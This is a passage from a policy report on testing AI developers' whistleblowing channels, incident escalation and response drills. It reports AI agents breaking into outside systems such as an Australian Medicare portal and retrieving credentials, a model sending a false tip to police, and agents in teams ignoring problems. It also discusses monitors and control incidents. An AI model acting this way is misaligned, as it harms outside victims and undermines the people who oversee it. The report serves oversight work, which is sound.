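Soltes also sent four written inquiries, each to about 160 companies that had a web form or email address. In one, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for a child's school. In another, a supervisor had asked for invoices to be held back. The other two concerned a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally and an employee who might lose work by refusing to drink with clients. Soltes made the inquiries more casual after experienced compliance officers said the first drafts were too precise and well formatted to pass as real reports.

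About 90% of the inquiries received a reply within two weeks, after an average of 4.7 days. This counts against the view that companies set up hotlines only for show. But the replies varied in quality. Of the 46 companies that gave a direct answer about the car park, roughly half approved the request and half refused it. Two companies treated the possible accounting fraud in the invoices as a matter for human resources.

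A prompt reply also doesn't mean anyone will investigate. Soltes cites a manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. At least seven calls over two years were about a single scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000.

### What a busy hotline indicates

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in fines. In a 2018 summary for a law school blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch conclude that a high number of reports does not necessarily mean more problems, and see it as evidence that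 managers are trying to deal with problems early.

The word "impact" in that title implies causation, which a correlation can't establish. Reports may prevent lawsuits by alerting managers in time. But conscientious managers could also both encourage reports and treat people well enough to avoid lawsuits, even if the reports prevented none. A company with many offices could separate these explanations by promoting its hotline in a random half of the offices and comparing what happened afterwards. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that the data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines.

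The study still gives a board good reason not to treat a lack of hotline reports as a good sign. But a board shouldn't set a target for the number of reports, because managers could meet it by encouraging trivial complaints.

Serious safety reports are probably rare even when a channel works. Soltes cites NAVEX figures for 2016, when the median company received 1.4 reports per 100 employees and 72% of all reports concerned workplace matters such as harassment. At those rates, an AI developer with 2,000 staff would receive about 28 reports a year, and about eight would concern something other than workplace matters. The people who handle reports might go years without seeing an allegation against the executive in charge of safety, so they could easily mishandle the first one.

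### A scripted-report test

An AI developer could adapt Soltes's method and follow the reports further, since it can see what happens inside the company. The example below assumes a developer with rules like Anthropic's. The control team should include a director and an outside lawyer. It should exclude the compliance staff who run the channel and the director who receives reports about the responsible officer, because the test covers their work.

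| Scripted report | Where it should go | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer reports, by name, that a safety evaluation used the wrong version of a model | The recipient the volunteer chose | Time to acknowledgement; whether the volunteer's manager finds out |
| An anonymous reporter alleges that the responsible officer hid staff objections from the chief executive | A board member, without passing through the officer's team | Who opened the file, and when |
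| An employee asks informally whether a review that is three days late breaks the policy | Someone who can interpret the policy | Time to an answer; whether the answer is correct |
| A complaint about a rude manager mentions a missing test result in its last paragraph | Human resources and a safety recipient | Whether the safety part reaches anyone |
| An anonymous report, sent on the evening before a holiday, is too vague to investigate | Back to the reporter, with a question | Whether the question arrives without exposing the reporter |

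The control team should write down the correct route and deadline for each report before sending it. OpenAI's deadline of two business days would be reasonable for an acknowledgement. The reports should arrive through different channels over several months. Employees should help write them so that they sound authentic.

To check for leaks, the control team can put a different invented detail in each report, such as the name of a meeting that never took place. If someone outside the case mentions the meeting, the team will know which report leaked. The team should also log in as an ordinary employee and ask the company's internal AI assistant about the allegation. If the assistant can search the compliance team's files, it could reveal a confidential report to anyone who asks.

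Anonymity can fail even if the software works. If only four people saw an evaluation result, a report that describes it narrows the suspects to four, whatever the hotline provider does with the sender's data. The control team could give such a report to an outside investigator and ask who probably wrote it. If the investigator guesses correctly, the company should warn staff about this risk and help them leave out identifying details. OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. A developer that makes this promise should also check whether its own laptops and network record who visits the reporting page.

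The quarterly update to the board provides another check. The control team can't verify the total number of reports, because it doesn't know how many real ones arrived, but it can look for the case numbers of the scripted ones. The vague report is especially suitable, because the fact that it was scripted can stay secret until staff have drafted the update. The director on the control team should remove it from the figures before the board relies on them.

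Some duties are easier to check without deception. An auditor could check SB 53's monthly updates by looking up their dates in real cases. A scripted report would have to stay open for two months to test the same duty, and would waste investigators' time. Testers shouldn't send invented reports to California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office, because that would divert public investigators and could be illegal.

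By the same arithmetic as for planted flaws, a channel that handled all five test reports correctly might still mishandle almost half of all reports. If an AI model sorts incoming reports, the company can test that step with hundreds of variants of a report.

### Fear, retaliation and costly reports

A scripted reporter risks none of the losses that real employees may fear, such as a promotion, a visa or shares worth more than their salary. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

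Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the objections and accused the executive of sexual discrimination, which the executive denies. By October, Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, was citing further firings at OpenAI as evidence against self-regulation. Koch leads AIWI and co-wrote the article with Sayidali, so much of this criticism comes from one group of advocates, though a company's account of a disputed firing is no more neutral.

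AIWI warns that over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who first reported internally. But most whistleblowers try their employer first, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people used each route without suffering retaliation.

One insider told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI may check on reporters 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of cases, but a poor performance review could come much later. A developer could ask an outsider to compare the pay, promotions and departures of named reporters with those of similar colleagues over two years. With so few reporters a year, the comparison would reveal only a severe pattern of retaliation, and it would miss everyone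 who reported anonymously or was too afraid to report.

A scripted report also can't show whether the company would act on a true report that seriously hurt its interests. This is because the control team has to reveal the test before a real launch decision, as with planted flaws. Under OpenAI's rules, staff can also handle a safety concern as promised without changing anything. If an employee reports that evaluators have too little time, Compliance can confirm that the Safety Advisory Group knows about the deadline and close the case. This is defensible because compliance staff shouldn't overrule technical experts, but AIWI found no way for the employee to appeal.

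An outside reviewer could read closed cases about safety concerns, with the reporters' consent, to check what decision-makers learned from each one and why they did or didn't change course. The reviewer should also ask how directors heard about past problems. If they heard by chance, as when an employee told an OpenAI director in a hallway about the unapproved GPT-4 test in India, the official routes probably failed.

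### Deceiving the investigators

Soltes's study raised ethical and legal problems that a developer would also face. Harvard decided that the study was not research on human subjects, because the inquiries went to companies, but the university's lawyers worried about fraudulent misrepresentation. Soltes therefore phrased the inquiries as questions about things that might happen, which gave companies little reason to start a costly investigation. Soltes also sent no follow-up information and agreed not to name the companies.

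As with planted flaws, a developer can announce the tests without giving dates. It also needs to give its testers written permission, because OpenAI's policy, for example, does not protect people who knowingly make false reports. Nobody should be falsely accused in a test without agreeing to it first. The responsible officer can agree in advance without spoiling the test, because the officer should never see the report.

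Staff may be more likely to mistake a real problem for a test here than with planted flaws, because even five scripted reports a year could nearly match the number of real reports that aren't about workplace matters. Most scripted reports should therefore be questions or minor concerns, and the control team should use a dramatic allegation perhaps once every year or two.

Investigators also need a safe way to find out whether a report is real. The outside lawyer could keep a list of the scripted reports' case numbers. Before interviewing anyone or taking other steps that could harm someone, the investigator would send the lawyer only the case number, and the lawyer would say whether it was on the list. By then, the testers would already have measured the acknowledgement and the routing. The investigator wouldn't check with the control team, because showing them a real report would expose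 the whistleblower to people who have no need to know.

Scripted reports could also discourage real whistleblowers, who may worry that nobody will believe them. The company can address this by telling staff how the tests work and publishing the results internally, including the failures. It could also hold an open drill in which every employee visits the reporting page on the same day and sends a harmless test message. The drill would involve no deception, reveal broken links, show everyone where the page is, and give each employee an innocent reason to have visited it.

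## How could incident escalation be tested?

A developer may first hear of an incident from a worried employee or from another source. OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, as summarized in its Frontier Governance Framework, also relies on automated monitoring, user complaints, calls from regulators or journalists, and reviews of past activity. The news must then reach someone who can stop the harm and, in many cases, someone outside the company who is suffering it, and testers can measure how long each takes.

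### Seven steps to time

| Step | The clock stops when | What OpenAI has published about it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or program flags the event | The sources listed above |
| Acknowledgement | A named person takes charge | Staff notify "appropriate internal teams" |
| Severity rating | Someone records a rating | The plan has procedures for deciding whether the event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is |
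| Decision | Someone with authority gives an order | Staff escalate "as appropriate" |
| Containment | The activity has stopped and someone has checked | Response teams act "if necessary" |
| Notice to those harmed | Someone who can act on the warning has read it | OpenAI considers whether outreach is "advisable" |
| Notice to government | The correct authority has the report | If the law requires a report, OpenAI sends it within the deadline |

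In the summary, OpenAI sets no time limit for any step inside the company and does not say who can order a halt. The full plan may do both. The 30-minute limit for urgent alerts comes from OpenAI's separate description of its monitoring system.

If staff complete each of the seven steps on time in 90% of incidents, and delays are independent, they complete all seven on time in only 48%. Managers who measured only the total time would know that the response was slow but not which step to fix.

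The steps needn't happen in this order. An engineer who can cut off an agent in two minutes shouldn't have to wait for a severity rating, and a good plan would give that engineer permission in advance.

A company can already measure part of its response time from ordinary alerts, because even a false alarm leaves a record of when the alert fired and when someone acknowledged it. Drills are most useful for steps that false alarms rarely reach, such as halting a training run or warning the owner of an outside server that the company's model has entered it.

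### What three US agencies recommend

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It uses the US government's new term for such systems, "super intelligence" or SI.

They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody, including an attacker, instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

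The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative.

This distinction affects escalation because a company may have a separate plan for each kind of incident, as OpenAI does. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in incidents at Hugging Face and on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI handled the first under a traditional security playbook but treated the second as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, as Nolan (2026)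 reported in *Fortune*.

The choice of playbook may explain the difference, but so may other factors, since OpenAI's leaders were busy with the Hugging Face incident at the time and had reason to avoid a second scandal. A company could test the label's effect by writing two descriptions of the same event, one beginning with a suspicious login and the other with odd behaviour by a model. It would give each version to half of its on-call staff and compare whom they would call.

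Staff can also classify the same event differently depending on which official definition they read. NSA (2026) announced the practices with a shorter definition, which requires an agent's actions to have "real-world impacts" and fall outside the user's intent. An agent that disables a monitor inside the company without harming anyone clearly fits the definition in the practices but may not fit the one in the announcement.

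Severity scores are also at an early stage. The agencies ask each developer to set its own indicators, criteria and scores for control incidents and near misses, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. Until a common scale exists, one company's level 2 could be another's level 4. Within a company, different people need to give the same event the same score. To check this, testers could ask a dozen on-call staff to rate ten past events separately. If only half of them would wake an executive for a given event, the criteria need rewriting.

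The practices also recommend drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, which goes further than Anthropic's and OpenAI's public policies. But the recommendation sets no frequency, and a company could satisfy it with a friendly discussion.

Another recommendation is to create channels through which outsiders can report a control incident. These are easy to test. The control team could run an agent that probes a server owned by a volunteer outside the company. The volunteer would write to the published address that one of the company's agents seems to be probing the server, and testers would time how long the message took to reach an engineer who could check.

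Other practices concern the end of an incident. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to have shutdown policies and to work with independent auditors who assess their controls and monitoring. They also want executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes, write after-action reports and strengthen their controls before they resume. An auditor would need much of the same material to check how a drill went.

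The agencies have created channels for sharing near misses as well as incidents. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and test the same people. But Hoefer points out that a candid report, which may set out what engineers knew and when, is also valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Staff who expect a lawsuit may write less down. A company can check for this by comparing its written accounts of drills, which carry no legal risk, with those of real near misses.

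### Responsibilities outside the company

The practices are part of a larger effort. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. In slides, NIST proposed two workstreams, one for cyberattacks on AI systems and one for misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November summary of the resulting report, lists future work, including updating NIST's general guidance on incident response, exploring new resources to help model developers prepare, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

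That last item is still unsettled for the victims of an incident. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, and the inbound channels are partly for victims, but the guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents. A hospital or government office that receives a warning from an AI developer has to work out its own response, and the Australian government's experience suggests this can be slow.

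### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used these messages to build a detailed timeline.

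| Date in 2026 | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | Up to 54 days after the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | 29 days after that record |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep | Almost 36 hours after the email |
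| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | Five days after the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials hear of it | Nine days after the email |

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable.

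Detection took longest. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident in July led it to review earlier activity across billions of runs. Without that incident, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find it.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A drill that begins with an alert on an engineer's screen would not test detection, which was the slowest step in both cases. Testers should instead begin with an event in the logs and see whether anyone notices it.

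OpenAI's 29-day delay in warning the agency had a different cause. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited to complete its investigation and later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The summary of OpenAI's response plan allows such a wait, because it has staff draw on the investigation and remediation when preparing a report to the authorities.

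Companies wait because an early warning may be wrong, but OpenAI's warning was still partly wrong after a month. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's statement of 28 September, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The error mattered because an agency that learns its credentials may be exposed can change them that day. A prompt first warning, marked as provisional and followed by corrections, would have served the agency better.

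The agency and the rest of the government caused some of the delay. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard a week after that. But OpenAI chose to email a general inbox about a break-in at a national health system. If it had phoned the agency's head of security, it would have known at once whether a person had received the warning. In a drill, testers should count a notice as complete only when a person has received it.

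In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and offered to help develop practical approaches to disclosure. It said it had strengthened its network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. The expanded monitoring should shorten the time it takes to detect an incident, and a drill could measure by how much. OpenAI also promised in September to publish a disclosure framework within weeks. If the framework set a fixed deadline for the first warning, testers could check whether OpenAI met it.

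### Hugging Face and the pause that followed

The breach at Hugging Face became public in July. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed a third party, METR, to investigate. It also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

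In this case OpenAI was much more open than it was with the Australians or about the wiki. It published its own account, which outsiders could compare with METR's. A company may well escalate a famous incident better than an obscure one, because executives are already watching the famous one. Testers should therefore use unremarkable events as well as alarming ones.

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed in August, though OpenAI attributed it to the preliminary evidence about its Astra model. To judge escalation from the pause, an outsider would need to know when someone at OpenAI first saw that evidence, when it reached someone who could order the pause, and how long the runs continued after the order.

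### What the legal deadlines measure

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the beginning of 2027. All three states define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way, and Fischer and Presta consider the definition too narrow to clearly cover any of the known cases in which agents broke out of their test environments.

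The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives its signatories deadlines for an initial report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

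Suppose all these limits had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, the EU's five days on 17 August, and California's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, two weeks after the last of these deadlines. Even a company that met every deadline could have left the victim, Services Australia, uninformed, because these rules require notice to authorities in California, New York, Illinois or Brussels, not in Australia.

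The 54 days before 12 August would not have counted, since these clocks start when the developer learns of the incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore comply more easily than one that monitors closely. "Discovery" is also ambiguous. It could mean when a program flags an event, when a person reads the alert, or when an investigator confirms it days later. For its own drills, a developer should start the clock at the event and record the time of each of these steps.

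The test should also check that staff know where to send a report, because a lawyer who has to find the right form, address and phone number at three in the morning may lose several hours of a 24-hour limit. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the force then put an official at the Department of War in charge of designing a reporting process. The three agencies behind the key practices have their own channels.

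### Rehearsing on live systems

Since 2006, Google has run a Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT), in which engineers deliberately cause failures in live systems and business processes to find weaknesses before a disaster exposes them. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). In one kind of scenario, an earthquake cuts off the Californian headquarters, and staff elsewhere have to manage without the people they normally ask.

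DiRT is a useful precedent because it tests people as well as machines, and because Google has accepted some disruption for it every year. Google is also a frontier AI developer, so at least one such company already has people who know how to run these exercises safely. But Google developed the programme to keep services running. In an AI incident, staff may have to do the opposite and shut down a system that is working well, against the wishes of colleagues who depend on it.

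### A night without the usual decision-maker

The first drill tests whether a company can act when the person who normally decides does not answer the phone. Staff know that the company holds unannounced drills, but not when they will happen.

At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a test agent belonging to the control team starts sending random data to a server that is not on its permitted list. The company secretly owns the server, and the contact details in its registration lead to a member of the control team, who poses as a small business owner. The head of security knows about the test and ignores all calls for three hours. The deputy named in the incident plan has not been told about it.

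The control team doesn't send an alert, because detection is the first step under test. If nobody has noticed by four o'clock, the team records a failure and triggers the usual alert by hand to test the remaining steps. This is like the leg-up that testers get in a live test at a bank, and the final report must mention it.

The test is most informative after the first call goes unanswered. The engineer may call the head of security five times before trying anyone else. The deputy may answer but prefer to wait until morning, especially if a previous deputy was criticized for overreacting. Afterwards, testers should ask the engineer and the deputy who they thought had the authority to decide, and compare their answers with the escalation plan.

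The drill can also include warning the victim. If an employee phones the supposed business owner, the control team can record the time of the call and whether the owner would have understood what to do. The lawyer who would notify the government also knows about the drill, and holds back the report so that the control team can check it.

A real incident could happen on the same night as the test, so the control team watches the real alerts throughout. The head of security keeps a second phone on, with a number that only the control team has.

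### Halting a training run

The second drill tests whether staff can stop a training run. On a weekday evening, the control team plants records in the monitoring system suggesting that a model in training has been contacting an outside server. The on-call team must decide whether to halt the run, find someone who can authorize the halt, and carry it out.

The company should start with a small training run that the control team has set up under an ordinary project name. This run should use the same scheduling software and permissions as the important runs, or the result won't apply to them. Once the drill works on the small run, the company can repeat it on a large one, just after the system has saved a checkpoint (a copy of the training state from which the run can resume).

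Halting a run that uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. If the halt lasts 90 minutes and the company loses another 30 minutes of work since the last checkpoint, the drill costs $80,000. That is a lot for an evening's exercise, but very little compared with the two-week pause in August.

A halted run may not stay stopped, because scheduling software often restarts failed jobs automatically. An engineer might halt a run at night and find it training again in the morning. Testers should keep watching for an hour after the halt. They should also record who approves the restart and what evidence that person asks for, since the agencies want executives to hear about the risks before a restart.

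As with planted flaws, testers also need innocent cases so that they can identify a team that halts every run. On another evening, the control team should plant records that look worrying but have an innocent explanation that a competent engineer can find in ten minutes. Testers should report the two results together.

| | Missing decision-maker | Halted training run |
|---|---|---|
| Main measures | Time to detection; time from the first unanswered call to an order; time until the agent is cut off; time until the "victim" hears from a person | Time from alert to order; time from order until the last process stops; whether the run restarts by itself; whether the checkpoint loads |
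| Measures of quality | Whether the severity rating matches the one agreed beforehand; errors in the warning and the draft report | Whether staff halt the run on the innocent evening; what evidence they require before restarting |
| Possible target | An order within 30 minutes of the first alert | All processes stopped within 60 minutes of the first alert |
| Stop at once if | A real incident begins; someone is about to contact the police, a regulator or the press; staff are about to shut down a service that customers use | A real incident begins; the checkpoint turns out to be damaged; staff are about to delete data or cut the power; other runs are affected |
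| Latest finish | 6 a.m. | Three hours after the alert |

Anyone on the control team should be able to stop either drill without giving a reason. If time runs out before staff finish a step, testers should record its time as, say, "more than four hours". Leaving the step out of the average would remove the worst failures from the results.

Neither drill can show what the chief executive would do about the company's most valuable run in the week before a launch. The chief executive has to approve any drill that might halt such a run, and so would know about it in advance. But if an order to stop takes two hours to carry out, the company has a problem even if its executives make good decisions.

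### When AI agents are on call

An AI system will often detect the first sign of trouble. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The three agencies advise against relying on AI alone for this monitoring.

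Using more agents doesn't necessarily make it more likely that one of them will raise the alarm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) found that agents working in teams checked less than agents working alone, and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as the safety lead helped. The agents were doing software and consulting tasks, so the effect might be weaker among agents whose only job is to monitor. A developer can test whether it is.

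The developer could run the first drill hundreds of times in a copy of its monitoring system, with one agent named as lead in half of the runs, and count how often any agent alerts a human and how quickly. It should also switch off the lead partway through some of the runs, just as the head of security stops answering the phone. The other agents may have learned to leave the alarm to the lead, in which case none of them would wake the engineer.

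## Who should run the tests, and who should see the results?

Whoever runs a test has to plant false records, decide how long the head of security won't answer the phone, and report afterwards how long the on-call team took to respond, even if it was four hours. The people who know enough to do this well usually work for the company, so they would be reporting their own employer's failures. Outsiders may find it easier to be blunt, but they need the company's permission for access and often its funding.

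| Tester | Access | Expertise | Dependence on the company | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's security team | The widest; it runs many of the controls itself | Knows the systems and how to attack them, but less about evaluations or reporting channels | Complete | Only what management approves |
| Internal audit | Wide by design, including staff and records | Knows controls and evidence; few auditors also know AI | Employees, but they answer to the board | Reports to the board, not the public |
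| Paid contractor | What the contract allows | Strong in security or compliance, rarely in frontier AI | Earns fees and wants repeat business | What the contract allows |
| Non-profit evaluator | What the company grants | Strong on AI models; little experience of reviewing companies | Needs goodwill for access, and sometimes money | Depends on the agreement |
| Government body | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | Struggles to recruit and keep specialists | Takes no fees, but faces political pressure | Can publish, within the law |

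### Testers inside the company

The security team is the obvious choice to run frequent tests of access to model weights, because it knows where a forgotten backup is likely to be and can easily repeat a failed test the following week. But a team that configured the alerts is poorly suited to judge why nobody answered them, and its head has a conflict of interest when reporting the results to the executives who set the team's budget.

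Internal audit is a permanent team that checks whether a company's risk management and controls work, and reports to the board of directors instead of senior management. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should have such a team and noted that none seemed to. Most directors work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them. If executives report that a risk is low, internal auditors can tell the board whether to trust the method behind that conclusion. Schuett suggested the auditors could look for dangerous capabilities that nobody tested, challenge biased readings of evaluation results, and commission an outside red team to attack the company's security.

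The studies Schuett cites from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have both internal audit and these strengths. Schuett concedes that auditors cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers can also find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and few people know both auditing and AI.

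Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could take their concerns to internal audit. This makes sense because the auditors don't answer to management, but they would then be part of the reporting channel and couldn't test it impartially. An outside lawyer would have to run that test.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares employing the auditors, hiring them all from outside, and mixing the two. It favours a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because the most sensitive material can then stay with employees. A company can also switch later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced auditors to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

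Gomez and colleagues warn that an audit of governance alone can miss a technical failure. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had not patched vulnerabilities it knew about. This is a good reason for internal auditors to commission live tests as well as interview people. Companies typically audit a high-risk area once a year, which is slow for an industry that releases a major AI model roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate Gomez and colleagues cite. A drill takes one evening, so auditors could order several between full audits.

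### Testers from outside

No single kind of outside firm has all the necessary skills. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) rated six kinds that could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They rated the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) high on compliance reviews and on handling secrets, but low on AI expertise. AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research had the AI expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. These ratings are informed judgements, since hardly any such reviews existed to compare. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an AI evaluator. An organizational red team could use a similar partnership, with a security firm attacking the systems that store the model weights and an AI evaluator designing the flaws to plant in an evaluation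 report.

Contractors have a financial reason to be lenient with the developers that pay them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The researchers want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers. A non-profit has no shareholders, but it can only test developers that keep inviting it. A contract that guaranteed access for several years would give it more freedom to criticize them.

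Every outsider with access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though the count includes third parties other than reviewers. Developers can reduce the risk by having reviewers read documents on site and logging which files they open.

A developer can't dismiss government testers after an embarrassing result. But Brundage and colleagues argue that governments would struggle to keep enough specialists and match the industry's pace, and that giving them the main role would concentrate too much power over AI in one institution. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, though several of them work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from such a market.

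Their point about expertise applies more strongly to evaluating models than to testing organizations. An official needs little knowledge of machine learning to time how long an alert takes to reach someone who can halt a training run. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the related assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and urge governments to build up both. The bank regimes suggest a workable division of labour, in which a regulator orders the test and approves its scope, and private testers carry out the attack.

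Until such a regulator exists, a developer could have its security team run frequent drills and hire a contractor for a lengthy live test of access to model weights. Internal audit could choose what to test and report the results to the board. A non-profit evaluator would be most useful for testing evaluation sign-off, which requires a tester who can recognize a misleading result.

### What outside reviews have delivered

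According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 still had the same access to AI systems as ordinary users. These evaluators mostly tested models and paid less attention to how companies manage risk. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

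They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits to reach the lowest level. METR saw unredacted drafts of the report but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. A review like this can expose a weak argument but could easily miss a false answer from the developer.

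METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The review disputed Anthropic's case that the risk was very low. METR wrote the second version to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and explained how the versions differed, so readers can see both the original criticism and what changed afterwards. Also in 2026, OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, deep access to test its internal monitoring. METR published their conclusions that October.

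Outsiders know much less about Anthropic's yearly procedural compliance review. Homewood and colleagues described Anthropic's commitment to these reviews in May 2025, so at least one should have taken place by now. No result appears to be public. Anthropic's log of policy updates contains none up to 26 May 2026, and Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to publish one. The review may have taken place and gone well, but outsiders can't check. AIWI refers to an "RSP review with METR" in which Anthropic shared some information about the use of its whistleblowing channel, but this may mean METR's review of a risk report.

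The closest public equivalent is Anthropic's own review in October 2024. Besides the late evaluation and the weak testing methods, it found that the company had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy without amending the text, which the policy could be read to require. An outside procedural reviewer should be good at catching this kind of lapse. Under the limits Anthropic sets, the reviewer wouldn't have to judge whether the new tests were better, as Anthropic believes they were.

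Homewood and colleagues report that G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has made a similar commitment. They also describe reviews in other industries. Technology companies often advertise a security certificate but show the full report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The World Association of Nuclear Operators reviews power plants and keeps the results confidential, though a plant may disclose that it was reviewed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires some online platforms and search engines to undergo independent compliance audits. These examples show that outsiders can regularly examine sensitive organizations, but not how much safer the reviews make them.

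### What happens to unwelcome findings

A tester with good access can still fail if managers don't want to hear the result. The best evidence about this in AI comes from 17 interviews that Ren and colleagues held in China. Ten interviewees worked at technology companies, five were university researchers and two worked on government-linked projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience.

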